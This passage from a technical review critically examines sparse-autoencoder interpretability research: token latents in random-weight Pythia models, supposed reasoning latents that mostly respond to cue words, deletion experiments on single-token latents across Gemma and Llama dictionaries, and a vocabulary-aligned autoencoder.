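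## Token latents that pass for learned concepts: random-weight models and "reasoning" latents

Dooms and Wilhelm rated 100 latents by hand, but most researchers now have a language model do the rating. Using its scores to compare a tokenized SAE with an ordinary one is a problem because token latents score very well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) got good scores for latents from language models with random weights, which had never learned a concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar confusion between tokens and concepts in latents that other researchers take for signs of reasoning.

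### How a language model grades a latent

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads snippets on which the latent fires strongly and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. It then uses the explanation to predict where the latent fires. Heap and colleagues mainly use a test called fuzzing, in which some tokens in each snippet are marked. The marked tokens activated the latent in only some of the snippets, and the model has to identify which ones. In a simpler test, detection, it only judges whether a snippet contains an activating token.

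The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random correctly marked snippet gets a higher rating than a random wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two correctly marked snippets get ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrongly marked ones get 0.7 and 0.2, the correctly marked snippet has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairings, and the score is 0.75.

If a latent fires only on "papers", an explanation that names the word lets the model judge every snippet correctly. For the "health hazard" latent, the model has to make a decision each time, such as whether slight protection from rust counts. The score therefore measures how easily a latent's pattern can be put into words, and a single word is the easiest pattern to describe. The lookup table removes the latents most likely to score highest, so a tokenized SAE might score lower than an ordinary dictionary and still have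 more interesting latents.

### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues argue that a good measure should separate a trained model from one with random weights. They tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each:

| Version | Weights | Does a token always enter as the same vector? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As released | Yes |
| Step-0 | As they were before training began | Yes, a random one |
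| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Yes, a random one |
| Re-randomized, embeddings excluded | The same noise, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices | Yes, the trained one |
| Control | Trained, but with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token | No |

The noise in the re-randomized versions matches the scale of the trained weights, which can differ a lot from the scale at the start of training. The scale seems to matter, since these versions resembled the trained model more closely than Step-0 did on the standard measures.

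For each version, Heap and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at several layers, with $k = 32$, an expansion factor of 64 and 100 million tokens of web text. This gives the largest model 262,144 latents per layer, or about five for every token in its vocabulary. They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and scored them.

In Pythia-6.9b, the curves for the trained model and all three random versions overlap, while the control stays near chance. The detection results are much the same. Heap and colleagues present these results only as charts, so one can't give a single figure for the remaining gap.

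The scores separate trained models from random ones better when the models are small. In Pythia-70m the random versions scored relatively low, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that automated scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The gap narrows as models grow, and by 410 million parameters the scores no longer distinguish the versions. Heap and colleagues suggest that bigger dictionaries have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. Their check on Pythia-160m doesn't obviously support this, because the results hardly changed between expansion factors of 16 and 128.

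A dictionary can also leave out much of the activation and still get good interpretability scores for the latents it has. On Pythia-1b, an expansion factor of 2 with only four active latents per token gave much worse reconstructions but similar interpretability scores. However, dictionaries trained on only one million tokens scored much lower in later layers.

### Token distribution entropy

The random versions do differ from the trained model in how many tokens each latent responds to. Heap and colleagues measure this with token distribution entropy. They take the examples on which latent $i$ fires most strongly, add up its activation on each vocabulary token $v$, and divide by the total to get a share $p_{i,v}$. The entropy is then

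$$H_i = -\sum_v p_{i,v} \log p_{i,v}$$

It is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as the activation spreads. Raising $e$ to the power $H_i$ gives an effective number of tokens, much like the one Gao and colleagues computed from squared activations. The first two rows below follow latents that Heap and colleagues list, though the amounts are invented:

| Latent | Total activation | Shares | $H_i$ | Effective tokens |
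|---|---|---|---|---|
| "papers", from a Step-0 model | 80 on "papers" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Economic development, from a trained model | 60 on "Development", 20 on "Authority" | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| A broad theme (invented) | 4 on each of 20 words | 0.05 each | 3.0 | 20 |

In trained models the entropy rises with depth, so latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens. In the random versions it is generally lower and doesn't rise. The control has high entropy at every layer, because no token has a consistent vector for a latent to detect.

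High entropy alone is therefore not a good sign. Heap and colleagues also plotted each latent's entropy against its score in Pythia-6.9b. In the control, entropy is high and scores are low. In the random versions, latents that respond to more tokens have worse scores, so the good average comes from latents that respond to few tokens. The trained model shows a weaker version of this trend, but it also has a group of latents with both high entropy and high scores, which respond to many tokens in a way that an explanation captures. That group is the paper's best evidence for learned concepts, and it can't be seen in the average score.

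The entropy measure ignores context, so a latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose has an entropy of zero, the same as one that fires on every "the". Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and say that entropy doesn't directly measure how abstract a latent is.

Automatic explanations can also mislead. In a model with random weights, one latent is active on the token "Stark" in all three of its listed examples, which mention a university town, a lighting designer and Tony Stark. Its automatic explanation is about people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the explanations might conclude that an untrained model has a concept of authority.

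### Token latents without learning

In a language model with random weights, a token's embedding still enters the residual stream, so the same token produces similar activations in different sentences. An autoencoder trained on these activations learns a latent for this repeated direction. This only requires the language model to keep tokens distinguishable.

Heap and colleagues state a more general version of this mathematically. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with $z$ mostly zeros, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change but the sparse code $z$ doesn't, so an autoencoder may still be able to find it. Real layers are not linear, and small experiments with random networks suggested that their outputs may even look sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in transformers.

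The control shows that token latents need a consistent vector per token, and that frequency alone isn't enough. It is easy to outperform, though, because fresh noise at every position leaves no information about the text in the activations, so no latent could have a meaningful explanation.

Token latents can appear without any learning in the language model and still pass the usual test. This doesn't make them artifacts in trained models, where the current token helps predict the next one. The result also doesn't show that dictionaries for trained models contain only such latents. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim this, and their entropy results suggest otherwise. But a researcher can't tell from a good average score which kind of dictionary they have. The study covers only one family of models and one text collection, and it uses only one model as grader.

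In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the dictionary instead. In one version, every decoder vector had to stay close to its random starting direction. The latents scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary training. The paper doesn't count token latents, and some of its examples are broader, such as words for kindness, so this result is weak evidence about the census of GPT-2.

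Their experiment on artificial data is more directly relevant. It uses 3,200 invented features, about 20 of them active at a time, and a dictionary with exactly 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When their frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000, it recovered 43% and missed the rarer ones. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute token latents to this effect, which appears here in data where the features differ only in frequency. Uneven frequency can't be the only problem, because three other designs recovered almost nothing even when the features were equally common.

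### Latents that seem to track reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often using words like "wait", "but" and "let". Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for the latents behind this behavior. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took a small set of latents from runs in which Pythia models reasoned step by step and swapped them into runs without such reasoning, which raised the log probability of the answer. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* introduces ReasonScore, a metric that selects latents active when a model uses words associated with human reasoning. A latent that only detects the token "wait" could score well on such a metric.

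Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent. It must fire much more on reasoning than on other text. It must not fire on ordinary text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must also keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They started with the usual selection method. From each of two collections of written-out reasoning and one of general web text, they sampled 1,000 texts, cut the inputs into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's maximum activation on every piece. They ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread:

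$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{other}}}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}}$$

If a latent's maximum activation averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with a spread of 5, then $d = 0.8$, which by convention is a large effect. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 latents for each of 22 combinations of model, layer, data and ranking method. The six models included Gemma 3 12B and a version of Llama 8B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

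### Inserting the cue words

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried three tokens at the front, three spread through the text, and three in place of random words. They also tried pairs, triples, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They recomputed $d$ between the web text with and without the insertions, and classified each latent by its largest effect across all the methods.

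Their main results cover 14 combinations, or 1,400 candidates. Pooled, they come out like this:

| Class | Effect of the insertions | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues' headline figure is that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to a few inserted tokens. This combines the first three classes, including weakly token-driven latents, which respond only slightly. Choosing the best of several insertion methods also makes small effects easier to find. The strictest class alone ranges from 23% to 66%, still a large share given that these latents had been selected as the 100 best signs of reasoning in their dictionaries.

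The effect was much weaker in the older Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of candidates were strictly token-driven and 44% to 57% were context-dependent. Two of the Gemma 2 combinations fall slightly below the 45%. Cue-word latents are therefore much more common in some models and dictionaries than in others.

Ma and colleagues compared the insertion methods in only one combination, where putting the tokens at the front had the largest effect for about 70% of latents. A token there has almost no context before it, like the bare tokens in the GPT-2 census, so a latent that fires on it can't need much. Its position could also contribute to the effect.

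Ma and colleagues also computed the share of each latent's activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens, a measure of token dependence that doesn't match the insertion results very well. For Gemma 3 4B at layer 17, this share was more than half for 32% of the candidates from the math reasoning data and 63% of those from the general reasoning data. Insertion gave the opposite order, with 58% strictly token-driven on math and 46% on general reasoning. The two measures can differ because a latent may fire on many different tokens and still need only one of them to fire.

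### Counterexamples for the rest

Latents that survived the insertions might respond to reasoning, or to a phrase that inserting a few tokens doesn't reproduce. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these latents per combination and used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. Gemini read the examples that activated each latent most strongly, proposed a pattern that the latent detects, and wrote two kinds of text. The first was non-reasoning text containing the pattern, which counted as a counterexample if the latent reached more than half its maximum activation on the original reasoning. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the latent, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each.

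None of the 248 latents in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, nor did any of the 374 tested across all models and ranking methods. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given". Most of these would count as contextual by the definition used here, so a latent that is not a token latent can still track only a stock phrase.

The result of zero out of 374 may mean that the test is too strict for any latent to pass. A strong language model with ten attempts could perhaps find three exceptions each way for almost any latent, including the one for health hazards. Running the same procedure on latents with well-established meanings would show how strict it is. Gemini both wrote the texts and made the final classification. The insertion results don't depend on its judgment, so they are stronger evidence.

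### Why a dictionary might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. They model an activation on reasoning text as the sum of a cue, which always points in the same direction, and the rest of the reasoning, which varies with wording and subject and is spread over many directions. An L1 penalty shrinks every active latent by $\lambda/2$, as described earlier, so any component smaller than that gets no latent.

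Suppose the cue has size 5, the rest also has size 5 but is spread over 100 directions, and $\lambda = 2$. The code keeps the cue at strength 4, which preserves 64% of its squared size. The rest has a typical size of 0.5 in each direction, below the threshold of 1, and by their theorem the code keeps at most about 5% of its squared size. TopK has a similar effect, because a few active latents can't cover 100 directions. This differs from absorption, which needs one concept to depend on another.

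The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a model represented backtracking along a single direction, for example, the penalty would preserve it, as it does the cue. Ma and colleagues present the calculation as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how training works.

### Steering and replies

Finally, Ma and colleagues tested whether the latents can be used to steer the model. They took the top three candidates from one layer of Gemma 3 12B and added each one's decoder vector to the residual stream at twice the latent's maximum activation. On AIME, a math competition, the model's accuracy was 26.7% without steering and between 10% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The abstract calls these changes minimal, although the largest drop on GPQA was 24.3 percentage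 points. Adding vectors that large may have disrupted the model, so the test is weak evidence about what the latents represent.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports better results from latents selected partly by keywords. It first keeps latents that raise the probability of keywords for a given reasoning strategy, then ranks them by how well they control the model. Steering with these latents moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

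This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, who expect that such steering can work. Pushing up a latent for "wait" makes the model more likely to write "wait", and a model that has written "wait" often checks its work, because it learned to do so in training. Steering the latent can therefore lead to checking even if the latent doesn't represent checking. Their evidence also concerns single latents, and they leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many latents or mixed with cue words in some of them. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a direct reply, although *Beyond Token Scale* includes a test on reasoning passages with the cue words removed.

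## Single-token latents in six models and what deleting them does

Heap and colleagues' random-weight models show that an autoencoder can produce token latents even when the language model has learned nothing. That leaves open whether a trained model uses the directions those latents represent. One way to find out is to delete a latent's contribution and see what changes. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this after searching 3.9 million latents in public dictionaries for those that respond to a single word:

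| Language model | Dictionaries | Layers | Latents per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | RES-JB | 12 | 24,576 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 | 16,384 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 | 16,384 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 26 | 16,384 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 32 | 32,768 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 32 | 32,768 |

Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which sets a latent's score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. LlamaScope was trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU. Cho and colleagues count RES-JB and Gemma Scope as one family and LlamaScope as another. A third family, BatchTopK dictionaries that a community member trained for the two smaller Gemma models, appears mainly in the deletion experiments.

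### Two detection rules

The activation rule starts from the 20 tokens on which a latent fires most strongly. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, the gap is

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Purity is the share of the 20 places that one word fills, ignoring capitals and leading spaces. A latent counts as single-token if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token is a whole word, meaning it starts with the word-boundary marker. For example, if a latent's two highest activations are 10 and 6.5, and forms of "recipe" fill 13 of the 20 places, its gap is 0.35 and its purity is 0.65. It passes if its top token is " recipe" with the leading space.

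The decoder rule needs no text. It compares a latent's decoder vector with every token's embedding and computes the same gap from the two highest cosine similarities. A latent passes if its gap is in the top 1% of its layer and its highest similarity is above 0.2. Cho and colleagues use this rule for the deletion experiments because the activation rule finds almost nothing in LlamaScope, a result they attribute to the conversion from TopK.

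Because of the 1% cutoff, the decoder rule can count at most about 164 single-token latents per layer in a dictionary of 16,384, however many there really are. The paper compares different designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and finds that single-token latents make up between 0.92% and 0.99% of the dictionary in most of them. It concludes that the activation function makes little difference there. But any design with enough token-like latents would end up just under 1%, so the similar percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion.

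### How common they are

The paper's main finding is that single-token latents make up 1.48% of the dictionary for GPT-2 small, 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B, 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B and almost none for LlamaScope. It presents this as a decline with model size and a 46-fold difference between Gemma Scope and LlamaScope at eight to nine billion parameters.

Most of this pattern disappears under the decoder rule. The paper's layer-by-layer counts add up as follows:

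| Dictionaries | Headline figure | Latents found by the decoder rule | Share of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 0.47% | 2,626 | 0.62% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 0.14% | 3,759 | 0.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | near zero | 2,872 | 0.27% |

The two Gemma models now have almost equal figures, and the 46-fold difference has shrunk to a factor of two. The real difference could be larger, because the 1% ceiling limits the Gemma figures. But LlamaScope clearly does have single-token latents, since all 2,872 fire on their supposed token at least once in a sample of about half a million tokens.

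The headline percentages also have different denominators. The 1.48% for GPT-2 is the 364 latents found across all twelve layers divided by the 24,576 latents in one layer. Dividing by all 294,912 latents gives 0.12%. The 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B can't have been calculated the same way as the 1.48%, because the paper gives 0.50% for layer 0 alone, and adding latents from the other 25 layers couldn't lower that figure.

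### Reconciling 1.48% with the GPT-2 census

Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents in layer 8 of RES-JB reconstruct common single tokens. Cho and colleagues found one single-token latent in that layer of the same dictionary. Of the 364 single-token latents they found, 331 (91%) are in layer 0, 17 are in layer 1, and no later layer has more than four.

The counts differ partly because their definitions differ. The census includes latents for groups of tokens, such as numbers, and latents that respond to a bare token but might also depend on context. This broader definition can't explain a count of one, because nine of the 21 latents that Dooms and Wilhelm labelled by hand respond to a single token. "Ste" and the letter L might fail the whole-word test, but "recipe", "told" and "example" are words, and at most one of these three can be the latent that passed.

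Loosening the thresholds raises the count a lot:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Whole word required | Latents | Divided by one layer | Divided by all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.4% |

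Dropping only the whole-word test multiplies the count by almost twelve. The paper doesn't explain this increase, which is surprising because most of GPT-2's vocabulary begins with a space. Even the loosest setting reaches only 4.4% of all latents, about a tenth of the census estimate. The 52% in the same row seems to agree with the census only because it uses a different denominator.

The gap test probably explains much of what remains. If the 20 places hold separate occurrences in text, even a latent that fires at strength 10 on every " recipe" and on nothing else would fail, because its two highest activations are both 10 and the gap is zero. A latent would have to fire unevenly on its own token to pass.

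Alternatively, each place might hold a different vocabulary item, with repeats merged. In that case, the rule rejects a latent that fires at 10 on " recipe" and at 8 on " recipes", even though Cho and colleagues define a single-token latent as one that covers a word and its variants. The purity formula suggests that the places are occurrences, because it counts how many places one token fills. The layer 0 results fit vocabulary items better, because occurrences of the same token in that layer differ only by position, which could hardly produce the 0.51 gap the paper lists for "triangle". Under either reading, the rule excludes latents that are clearly single-token.

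Layer 0 gives the clearest measure of how many latents the activation rule excludes. Activations there contain only the token's embedding and position, so every live latent that doesn't track position must be a token latent in the broad sense. About 80% of the 24,576 latents are alive, or roughly 19,700, and the activation rule picks out 331 of them. Many of the others respond to several tokens and so aren't single-token latents, but it would be strange if that were true of 98% of the live latents.

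The concentration in layer 0 also depends partly on where the autoencoders read the residual stream. Gemma Scope's read it after a layer has run and RES-JB's read it before, so the GPT-2 counterpart of Gemma's layer 0 is layer 1, which has 17 single-token latents. Cho and colleagues contrast GPT-2's concentrated pattern with a more even spread in Gemma, but they used the activation rule to detect the latents in GPT-2 and the decoder rule in Gemma.

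The count also varies within GPT-2. When the researchers exported the activation data again and used the top 10 tokens instead of the top 20, the same thresholds gave 164 latents. They warn that the two exports aren't on a common scale. I would treat 1.48% as the share of latents that pass one strict filter, and the census as the better guide to how much of the dictionary depends on tokens.

### Which words get a latent

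Dooms and Wilhelm argue that the most common tokens get their own latents and rarer ones share. Cho and colleagues report a seemingly opposite pattern in layer 0 of GPT-2, where 66.5% of single-token latents belong to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, compared with 26.7% of other latents. Tokens in the top 1,000 account for only 5.7% of single-token latents but 20.4% of the others. They call the middle range a "Goldilocks zone", where words are common enough to warrant a latent but not so common that the model can represent them through context.

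The comparison changes if one asks how many tokens each range contains. The shares convert to approximate counts like this:

| Frequency rank | Tokens in the range | Single-token latents | Per 1,000 tokens | Other latents per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 19 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 220 | 24 | 720 |
| Beyond 10,000 | 40,257 | 92 | 2.3 | 320 |

Very common tokens are almost as likely as middle-range tokens to have a latent that passes the rule, and about eight times as likely as rare tokens. Each very common token is also the top token of roughly five latents that fail the rule. Common tokens therefore have by far the most latents, as expected from the imbalance argument. The middle range stands out only because the paper compares single-token latents with the rest of the dictionary, which common tokens dominate.

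The paper's explanation for the scarcity of very common words can't be right for this layer, because the activation doesn't contain any context yet. More likely, their latents fail the gap or purity test, for example because "in", " in" and " In" all produce strong activations.

### Deleting a latent

The deletion experiments ran on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText. Wherever a latent $i$ fired with activation $f_i$, Cho and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and let the rest of the model run on the result:

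$$x' = x - f_i\, d_i$$

They then recorded how the logit of the latent's token changed, averaged over all positions where the latent had been active. In each layer, they tested whether the logit fell more for single-token latents than for randomly chosen latents of similar activation strength, and corrected for having run so many tests. It did in 178 of 208 layers:

| Dictionaries | Layers with a significant fall | Median change in logit | Layers whose deletions disturb a later layer |
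|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 |

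Significant effects can still be small. For example, a logit change of −0.0055 lowers a token's odds by about half a percent. The typical effect is substantial only in Llama-3.1-8B, where the median deletion lowers the odds by 31%. The means are larger than the medians because a few latents have big effects, and in the Gemma models the means grow with depth. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the mean fall in the logit is 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter.

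The latent for " recipe" fires on that token, where the model is predicting the next one. The logit measured in the experiment is therefore the score for a second " recipe" right after the first. Text almost never continues that way, so lowering the score takes nothing useful from the model and could even improve its predictions slightly by leaving more probability for "for" or "calls". The study doesn't report how deletion changes the probability of the word that actually came next, so "causally necessary" in the title is stronger than the measurement supports.

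The fall is also partly built in. A model computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's row, $u_t$, in an output table called the unembedding matrix. If the deletion passed straight through to the output, it would change the logit, before the model's final normalization, by

$$\Delta_t = -f_i\,(d_i \cdot u_t)$$

Gemma 2 ties its weights, using the same table for input embeddings and for output, so $u_t$ equals the embedding $e(t)$. The decoder rule selects latents whose decoder vectors point along $e(t)$, so their dot product with $u_t$ is positive. Deleting one of these latents therefore lowers the logit of $t$ unless later layers make up for the loss.

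Depth matters for the same reason. In the Gemma models, deletions in late layers change the output most, and few layers remain in which the network could compensate. Deletions in early layers disturb the layers that follow. The paper reports the total disturbance, which is 4 to 16 times larger for the first quarter of the layers than for the last. If this total is a sum over the later layers, their number alone would produce a factor of about nine, because in a model with 26 layers the first six have about 22 layers after them on average and the last six have two or three.

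Llama-3.1-8B doesn't show the Gemma pattern. Its mean fall is largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and only 0.11 by layer 30. This model has separate input and output tables, so removing a direction that matches the input embedding doesn't automatically lower the logit. Most of the effect at layer 1 probably passes through later layers that read the token's identity. I think this is the paper's best evidence that a language model uses what a token latent represents.

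### The controls

Deleting any latent might lower logits a little, so Cho and colleagues compared each single-token latent with random latents whose average activation when active was within a factor of two of its own. They measured both at the same positions. The single-token latents had larger effects even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so activation strength alone doesn't explain the difference.

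However, the paper doesn't say that control latents had to be active at the positions where their effects were measured. A random latent is inactive at nearly every position, and subtracting an inactive latent does nothing. The controls' median effect was almost exactly zero in all seven sets, as we would expect if most of the controls were inactive.

To control separately for the built-in fall, the researchers searched for ordinary latents whose decoder vectors were as aligned with a token's embedding as its single-token latent was, to within 0.02 in cosine similarity. They found very few. In Gemma-2-2B, the typical single-token latent had between zero and two such counterparts among more than 16,000 latents. The 315 controls they found across five layers had a median effect of about zero, compared with −0.0032 for single-token latents.

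Where no match existed, they took the five nearest latents, which were much less aligned. The single-token latents still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine layers tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the controls did a good deal of damage themselves:

| Llama-3.1-8B layer | Single-token latents | Nearest controls | Controls as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 | 69% |
| 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 | 43% |
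| 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 | 35% |
| 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 | 54% |

So deleting a direction only loosely related to the token's embedding can produce a third to two thirds of the effect. The paper acknowledges this geometric component.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a stricter comparison on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected latents whose decoder vectors raise the logits of a coherent cluster of tokens, such as "your" in several spellings and languages. They paired each with a control latent from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a matching norm but no such cluster. Deleting the selected latent changed its top token's logit more than deleting the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the selected latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

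These effects are far larger than those in most of Cho and colleagues' experiments, but Liu and Deng measured each latent on the one prompt where it fires most strongly. They also chose latents by the tokens each latent promotes, not the tokens that activate it, so many of the latents may not be token latents.

### Does the dictionary family matter?

According to the abstract of Cho and colleagues' paper, latents from different families play different causal roles on the same base model, and LlamaScope's are "locally redundant". The evidence for redundancy is how often latents recover, meaning that the rank of a latent's token after the deletion is at most twice its original value. The ranks come from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and ranks all tokens by the resulting scores. LlamaScope latents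 recovered 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2.

But LlamaScope was never tested on a Gemma model, or Gemma Scope on Llama, so the two SAE families differ in base model as well as in training. The base models also differ in whether they tie their embedding and output weights. Gemma 2 does, so the current token's embedding is also its output direction. The logit lens can therefore detect the token early on, and deleting a latent along that direction should worsen the token's rank. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding and output directions differ, so the token may already have a poor rank that deletion barely changes.

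Liu and Deng found the same split when they measured which latents line up with clusters of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents in early layers line up with the input table and almost none line up with the output table. In the last layer, more than half line up with the output table. In Gemma 2, the two measures give similar results at every depth. The high recovery for LlamaScope could therefore reflect the model's weights rather than redundancy in the dictionary. DeepSeek-R1 8B is another reason for doubt, because it shares Llama-3.1-8B's architecture and dictionary family but its median effect is about 120 times smaller.

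Comparisons within one model are more convincing. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK dictionaries both had a latent for the same token at the same layer of the same Gemma model. Deleting the BatchTopK latents disturbed later layers almost twice as much, although recovery was about the same for both. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Deletion disturbed a similar number of later layers with both dictionaries in 93% of cases for code and math tokens, but in 29% for function words.

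Sparsity explains some of this. In a series of TopK dictionaries for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean fall in the logit was 0.152 at $k = 25$, 0.094 at 50, 0.060 at 75 and 0.036 at 100. With fewer latents active, each one carries more of the token's contribution, so deleting it removes more. JumpReLU dictionaries on the same layer showed no such trend. A latent's causal effect therefore depends partly on how its dictionary divides up the activation, and can't be read purely as a fact about the model.

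### Are token latents artefacts?

The deletion results are evidence against the claim that token latents are artefacts in the sense that they represent directions the model ignores. In Llama-3.1-8B at least, removing such a direction early on has a large effect later. Dooms and Wilhelm never claimed that the model ignores these directions, since their lookup table is meant to supply the same contribution. Deleting a row of the table should therefore have a similar effect, so anyone who traces a computation through a tokenized SAE has to include the rows.

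The results also don't show that the model learned anything. In a random-weight model with tied weights, subtracting a token's embedding direction would lower that token's logit, as it does in Gemma. Running the deletion test on such a model would show how much of the effect comes from the architecture alone, but Cho and colleagues didn't do this.

A more useful test would measure how deleting a latent affects a prediction that depends on its token, as Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test did for "short". A similar test on ordinary text would delete the "recipe" latent and measure the loss on the words that follow.

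### Naming every latent after a token

In *VASAE*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) pull the whole dictionary towards the vocabulary rather than trying to reduce the number of token latents. They aim to give each latent a name during training, so that nobody has to work one out afterwards from examples.

For each decoder vector, the method finds the token embedding $e(v)$ with the highest cosine similarity:

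$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, e(v))$$

Training then minimizes the reconstruction error minus a small multiple of the average $s_i$. The decoder vectors can still move, so a latent's nearest token can change during training. After training, each latent takes the name of its nearest token. The dictionaries use $k = 32$ and have as many latents as the vocabulary has tokens (50,257 for GPT-2 small).

An ordinary dictionary trained the same way had similarities of about 0.1 to 0.2, and none of its latents reached 0.8. With the extra term, 89% to 94% of the latents passed 0.8 in GPT-2's layers 0 to 10, and 68.5% in layer 11. Both dictionaries explained 96.5% of the variance on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8% of the latents aligned at layer 0, but alignment was unstable in the last layer.

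Zhang and colleagues also tried fixing the decoder to the embedding table, so that each latent corresponded to exactly one token. This reconstructed GPT-2's activations worse than always predicting their mean. They conclude that the dictionary needs some freedom, but the fixed version also seems to lack the bias vector $b_{dec}$, and leaving that out would worsen reconstruction whatever the latents were.

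Moving 90% of the decoder vectors from a similarity of 0.15 to nearly 1 ought to reduce the variance explained, yet at layer 5 of GPT-2 it was 0.9938 with and without the extra term. One explanation is that many of the vectors that moved were hardly in use. A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so only the extra term acts on it, pulling it towards the nearest embedding. It would end up perfectly aligned with a token it never represents. The reported percentages cover the full dictionary, and the paper doesn't say how many latents are dead. A fair figure would include only latents that fire, weighted by how often they do.

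Names aren't unique either, since about 45,000 aligned latents share roughly 27,000 names, which cover only 53% to 56% of GPT-2's tokens. A latent's name also comes from its decoder vector alone and doesn't limit when the latent fires. In the paper's main example, a sentence about a cafe on Baker Street, the strongest aligned latents had names such as "located", "Street" and "corner", which mostly repeat words in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues describe the names as a starting point for inspection and say they don't support any causal interpretation.

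### A dictionary without training

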